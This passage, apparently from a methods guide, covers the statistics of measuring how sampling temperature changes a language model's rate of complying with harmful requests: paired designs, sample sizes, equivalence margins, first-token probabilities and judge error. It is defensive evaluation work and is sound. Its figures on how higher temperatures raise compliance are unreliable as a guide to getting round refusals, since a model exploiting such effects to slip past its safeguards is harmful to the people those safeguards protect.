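| 300 | 20 | 2.2 points |
| 1,200 | 5 | 1.7 points |
| 6,000 | 1 | 1.5 points |

For a fixed total number of answers, using more requests always gives a more precise average, because extra answers to the same request shrink only the second term of the formula. With 300 requests, the smallest detectable change can't fall below 1.6 points, however many answers are collected for each. Larsen's design, with 876 requests and five answers to each per temperature, could detect a change of about 1.9 points under the same assumptions.

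Pairing, which means using the same requests at both temperatures, makes much smaller changes detectable. With a different set of 300 requests at each temperature, 20 answers to each request, and an average compliance rate of 20%, the smallest detectable change would be 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 with pairing. Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. An ordinary comparison between two models needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance, but pairing the problems and averaging several answers to each reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

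Even with pairing, a small set of requests can miss a small effect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how fine-tuning changes models' behaviour. One part of the test used 35 harmful requests, and the smallest change in compliance it could detect was between 11 and 23 points, depending on the comparison. A temperature effect of two or three points would be far too small to detect with that many requests.

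The formulas also assume that the requests are unrelated. Ten versions of one bomb question may all respond to temperature in the same way, so they provide less information than ten unrelated requests. Miller found that allowing for such groups can triple the standard error. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that the usual correction gives standard errors that are too small when there are only a few groups. Someone who combines requests from three collections should therefore check whether the result holds in each one.

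Researchers who control the sampling software can also use the same random numbers at both temperatures. Suppose a request has a refusal margin of 2, so the model complies 12% of the time at T = 1 and 27% at T = 2. With separate random numbers, the two outcomes would differ in about 32% of pairs, often by chance alone. With shared numbers, they would differ in only 15%, always because of the temperature. In this example, sharing random numbers cuts the number of answers needed by 58%.

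*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare different models, but not temperatures, and needed up to 75% fewer samples. The saving would probably be smaller for whole answers than in the two-token example, because the texts diverge once one token differs.

Testing only at T = 0 would avoid most of the sampling noise, but it wouldn't measure how the model behaves at higher temperatures. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at the new temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Its average score is 67% at T = 1 but 75% at T = 0, because greedy decoding always picks the more likely answer.

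### Borderline requests and the logistic model

A request that the model refuses every time, at every temperature, provides almost no information about the effect. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests are like this, and compliance with the other 100 rises by 20 points. The average rises by only 2 points, and 90% of the answers come from requests that don't help detect that rise.

A small pilot can identify borderline requests, which the model sometimes complies with and sometimes refuses. The researcher should then collect new answers to these requests for the main test, because some will have looked borderline in the pilot only by luck. Results from borderline requests don't apply to harmful requests in general. To estimate the average across all requests, the researcher should also test a random sample of the remaining requests and weight each group by its share of the full set.

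Logistic regression can combine the results from several temperatures. It models the log-odds of compliance, log(p/q), as a straight line:

log-odds of compliance for request r = a_r + b × (1/T)

Each request has its own term, a_r, and all requests share the slope, b. The predictor is 1/T because the margin formula gives log-odds of -D/T, which is linear in 1/T but not in T.

The separate term for each request allows for different numbers of refusing and complying openings. If one refusing token leads each of 100 complying tokens by D logits, the log-odds of compliance are log(100) - D/T. In the earlier example of this kind, where compliance rose from 0.01% to 77%, D was 6.8:

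| T | 1/T | Log-odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | -9.0 |
| 1 | 1 | -2.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Each 0.5 decrease in 1/T raises the log-odds by 3.4. Going from T = 0.5 to T = 1 therefore raises the log-odds twice as much as going from T = 1 to T = 2. Whole answers involve many draws, so this linear relationship is only an approximation, and the researcher should check it by comparing the fitted rates with the observed ones.

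Temperatures of 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced in 1/T, which makes a curve easier to notice. Greedy decoding (T = 0) can't go into the statistical model because 1/T would be infinite, so it needs a separate comparison.

Opposite effects on different requests can cancel out in the shared slope, so a second version of the statistical model should give each request its own slope and estimate how much the slopes vary. Ordinary fitting exaggerates the shared slope when there are many requests with few answers each. Conditional logistic regression avoids this by comparing answers only within each request, so it drops any request whose answers all have the same outcome.

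The logistic model's slope is in log-odds, which are hard to interpret as a risk. The paired change in percentage points is a better main result, with the logistic model as a check on the shape of the effect.

### Finding the requests that change

A test with many requests and few answers to each can estimate the average change in compliance well, but it is poor at identifying which requests changed. To detect a rise in compliance from 5% to 15% on a single request with 80% power, a researcher would need about 140 answers at each temperature. With 20 answers at each, the researcher could reasonably expect to detect only a much larger rise, such as from about 10% to 50%.

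Having few answers per request also makes it hard to see how much the effect of temperature varies between requests. In the example above, the true changes have a variance of 0.01. With five answers at each temperature, the observed changes would have a variance of 0.042, more than three quarters of it from random draws. With 20 answers, the variance would be 0.018, less than half of it from random draws. A researcher can subtract the expected noise to estimate the true variation, but this doesn't show which requests are responsible for it.

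Larsen measured how many answers are enough to find a request's most common label. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen repeatedly picked some of the answers at random and checked whether their majority label matched that of the full set:

| Answers per request | All temperatures pooled | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
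| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | | | | |
| 20 | 100% | | | | |

Larsen recommends sampling one answer under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures. The 100% figures are guaranteed by the method, because they compare a full set of answers with itself. The figures for three answers at a single temperature are also somewhat too high, because those three make up most of the five they are compared with.

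These sample sizes are reasonable for finding the usual label but much too small for finding flips. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, the majority label is refusal, and three answers will all be refusals about 86% of the time. Larsen's measure would count that as agreement, even though the test had missed the compliance. A researcher would need 59 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the model comply at least once.

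Testing every request separately also produces false alarms. With 300 requests and a 5% false alarm rate, about 15 could appear to change even if none did. The largest apparent changes will also tend to be exaggerated. Kaplan had this problem with a different behaviour. A preliminary run found a drop of about 18 points on questions about self-interest, and Kaplan chose that topic and one other for further study because they showed the clearest changes. On newly written questions, the drop was 12 points. Sampling new answers to the requests that seem to have changed gives a fairer estimate.

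### Why a non-significant result doesn't show a flat profile

A slope is not statistically significant if random variation could easily produce one at least as steep even if temperature had no effect. The same data may also be compatible with a large effect. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, a guide for scientists, describes such a result as an absence of evidence for a difference, which isn't evidence that there is no difference.

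An influential early study of temperature, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024), has this weakness. It tested nine models on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine, at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. It found no significant effect on accuracy and recommended T = 0 for solving problems, on the grounds that this setting makes answers more reproducible without reducing accuracy.

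In Renze and Guven's study, eight of the nine models answered only 100 questions, ten times each at every temperature. The ninth, GPT-3.5, also answered a set of 1,000. On the 100 questions, seven of the nine p-values were above 0.95. If temperature had no effect and the test suited the data, only about one p-value in 20 should be that high. The p-values were probably this high because the test didn't pair results from the same question across temperatures. The large differences between easy and hard questions therefore counted as noise and could have hidden a small effect. Renze and Guven report that accuracy fell gradually in most of the models as the temperature rose, though not significantly.

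The averages may also have hidden changes. On the legal reasoning and mathematics exams, GPT-3.5's accuracy on individual problems changed significantly with temperature, but its average accuracy stayed similar. The study tested problem solving, so it provides no direct evidence about refusal.

*What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (Helzner, 2026) reports a flat result with a clearer measure of its uncertainty. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation, with 300 choices at each of five temperatures. Helzner estimated how strongly each model favoured the option with the highest expected value under a statistical model fitted to its choices, and how this sensitivity changed with temperature.

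| Model | Temperatures | Estimated slope | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 to 1.5 | -31 | -66 to -8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 to 1 | -3.6 | -54 to 39 |

Helzner concludes that the decline found in GPT-4o did not reproduce in Claude and that the effect is absent at the design's resolution. But Claude's interval includes both GPT-4o's slope of -31 and a steep rise, so the data can't rule out either. Helzner estimates an 82% probability that GPT-4o's slope is the lower of the two, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

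Helzner notes that Claude's narrower temperature range made the slope harder to measure. If the estimate stayed at -3.6, excluding a slope of -31 would take roughly three times as many choices. Excluding smaller declines would take many more.

With enough data, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. Larsen's test of whether stability changes with temperature gave a p-value below 0.001, but the effect size was only 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers should therefore report the size of a change and its uncertainty interval, whether or not the change is significant.

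### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test can support a claim that temperature makes no practical difference. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest change in compliance that would be too small to matter. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, the standard method, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*. One checks whether the data rule out a rise larger than the margin, and the other does the same for a fall. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin.

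Ordinary significance tests and equivalence tests answer different questions, so a result can pass both, either or neither, as *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* explains. With a margin of 2 points, the possibilities are:

| Estimated change | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 points | -0.8 to +1.4 | No change detected, and any change is smaller than the margin |
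| +1.2 points | +0.6 to +1.8 | A real rise, but smaller than the margin |
| +2.5 points | +1.0 to +4.0 | A real rise that may exceed the margin |
| +0.5 points | -3.0 to +4.0 | Too little data to tell |

People could describe both the first and last results as "no significant effect", but only the first supports a claim that the profile is nearly flat.

If the compliance rate is p at both temperatures, the number of independent answers needed at each is

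n = (1.645 + 1.282)^2 × 2 × p × q / margin^2

For a rate of 20% and a margin of 2 points, n is about 6,850. The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level of each one-sided test. The 1.282 corresponds to 90% power for each test. Both tests must succeed, so each can fail 10% of the time if the pair is to succeed 80% of the time. By comparison, detecting a rise from 20% to 22% takes about 6,500 answers at each temperature.

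*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which would give a sample size of about 4,950 answers. A test of that size would pass only about 60% of the time even if the two rates were identical, so the paper's published sample sizes are too small for its stated 80% power.

A paired design can reduce the number needed. Under the same assumptions, with five answers to each request at each temperature, about 900 requests would be enough for a 2-point margin, or 4,500 answers per temperature. The test measures only the average change, so the compliance rate on individual requests could still rise or fall by 10 points or more.

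These calculations assume a true change of exactly zero. If the true change were a 1-point rise in compliance, showing that the rise is below 2 points would take about 19,800 independent answers at each temperature. Since the measured effects up to T = 1 range from about zero to three points, a study with a 2-point margin may well fail to show equivalence, and that could be the correct result.

The margin should depend on how much harm additional compliance would cause and on the starting compliance rate. A rise of 2 percentage points increases the number of compliant answers by a tenth if the starting rate is 20%, but by over a third if it is 5.5%.

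Researchers should also choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can always pick one that the data satisfy. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin the data support, so readers can judge whether it is small enough.

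### When no answer complies

If a model refuses every time, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true refusal rate is still uncertain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn more generally in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such formulas are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points.

A better method is to calculate the highest compliance rate that would still be consistent with the result. If the model complies with probability p, the probability of n refusals in a row is (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If all 300 responses in a test are refusals, the 95% upper limit on p is about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 refusals in a row.

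For estimating compliance with harmful requests in general, more answers to the same requests are less useful than answers to new ones. Suppose a model refuses in all 20 answers to each of 300 requests. The 95% upper limit on its average compliance rate for those 300 requests is 3/6,000, or 0.05%. But if the model always complies with 1% of all harmful requests, a random sample of 300 would miss every one of them about 5% of the time, so the upper limit for harmful requests in general is still about 1%.

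### Calculating the first token's probabilities

With an open-weight model, researchers can calculate part of the temperature profile without sampling. They run the network once on a request, store the logits for the first token of the answer, and apply the softmax at any number of temperatures. At each temperature, they add up the probabilities of the refusing openings and, separately, those of the complying openings. If the deployed system drops unlikely tokens, they should apply the same rule to the stored logits.

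Miller recommends this kind of calculation for models that answer without a chain of thought, because it removes the noise from random draws and leaves only the first term of the paired formula. If the changes again have a standard deviation of 10 points, the test can detect an average change of 1.6 points with 300 requests, or 0.8 points with 1,200. For 300 requests, the calculation takes 300 forward passes, while the sampled design takes 12,000 full answers, 20 per request at each of two temperatures.

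Some first tokens don't show whether the model will refuse. For example, "I" could begin "I'm sorry" or "I can help". The researcher can add "I" to the text, run the model again and calculate the probabilities of the second token. The probability of a two-token opening at temperature T is the product of the two tokens' probabilities, each calculated at T.

A complying opening doesn't guarantee a compliant answer, so the method still needs to check some sampled answers. Suppose 80% of answers beginning with "Sure" comply, as do 1% of those beginning with "Sorry" and none of those beginning with "Lamp". At T = 1, the three-token model from the first section begins with "Sure" 11.4% of the time and "Sorry" 84.4% of the time, so its compliance rate is 0.114 × 0.80 + 0.844 × 0.01, or about 10%. At T = 2, the same calculation gives 19%.

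This estimate is more precise than counting compliant answers, because it uses each opening's exact probability instead of the number of times that opening happened to appear. But the researcher has to measure the 80% and the 1% separately at each temperature, because temperature also affects later tokens. The method helps little with models that reason before answering, because their first token usually begins the chain of thought.

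### Errors that more answers can't remove

Collecting more answers reduces sampling noise but doesn't correct a biased judge, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out for tests scored by a language model. If the judge's false positives rise with temperature, a larger test will only measure the resulting false trend more precisely.

Studies seem to disagree about how much the judge matters because they count different kinds of judge error. Kaplan measured how often one judge changed its own label when it scored the same answer twice, which leaves out mistakes the judge makes consistently. By that measure, the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, so more questions would help more than a better judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) included disagreement between judges and found that averaging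 over several judges reduced variance more than any other single change.

Checking whether a judge's error rates change with temperature takes a lot of human labelling. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of non-compliant answers as compliant, people would need to label about 750 such answers at each temperature to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. Howard and colleagues had people check 50 answers, which is far too few for this.

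### A protocol

The following steps are for one model at two or more temperatures.

1. **Write the analysis plan first.** It should name the main quantity, the temperatures, the truncation rule, the equivalence margin, the number of requests and answers, and the treatment of partial compliance. The researcher should label any analysis added later as exploratory.

2. **Run a pilot.** Use it to find borderline requests and to estimate Var(d) and the average of p × q. Small pilots estimate these badly, so it is safer to plan for somewhat larger values, and the main test should use new answers.

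3. **Check that the setting works.** Harmless questions with many possible answers will show whether the system responds to temperature at all.

4. **Compare the model with itself.** Two batches of answers at the same temperature should differ only by chance. Kaplan ran this check 40 times on one set of questions, and the 95% interval excluded zero twice, which is what chance would produce.

5. **Mix the temperatures together.** Send each request at every temperature in random order on the same machines. Kaplan found that results for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as large as many temperature effects.

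6. **Hide the temperature from the judge.** Shuffle the answers, remove any label that identifies the setting, and use the same judge throughout. Running the judge with greedy decoding makes its labels more consistent.

7. **Count degenerate output separately.** Report compliant answers as a share of all answers and as a share of coherent ones. If the two trends differ, incoherent text accounts for the difference.

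8. **Measure the judge's errors at each temperature.** People should label random samples of the answers that the judge called compliant and of those it didn't, without knowing the temperature. If the error rates differ, correct the compliance rates before comparing them.

9. **Report the paired change with its interval.** Calculate the interval by resampling whole requests, so that 20 answers to one request don't count as 20 independent requests. Report the equivalence result, the variation between requests and the best-of-K rates alongside it, and publish the labels for every answer.

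10. **Follow up on the requests that changed.** Draw a new batch of answers to confirm the changes. For a model that reasons first, resample answers from fixed chains of thought to see whether the temperature acts on the chain or on the answer. With open weights, train a probe on the state before the first token, using other requests, and test whether the requests that changed had weaker refusal scores than those that didn't.
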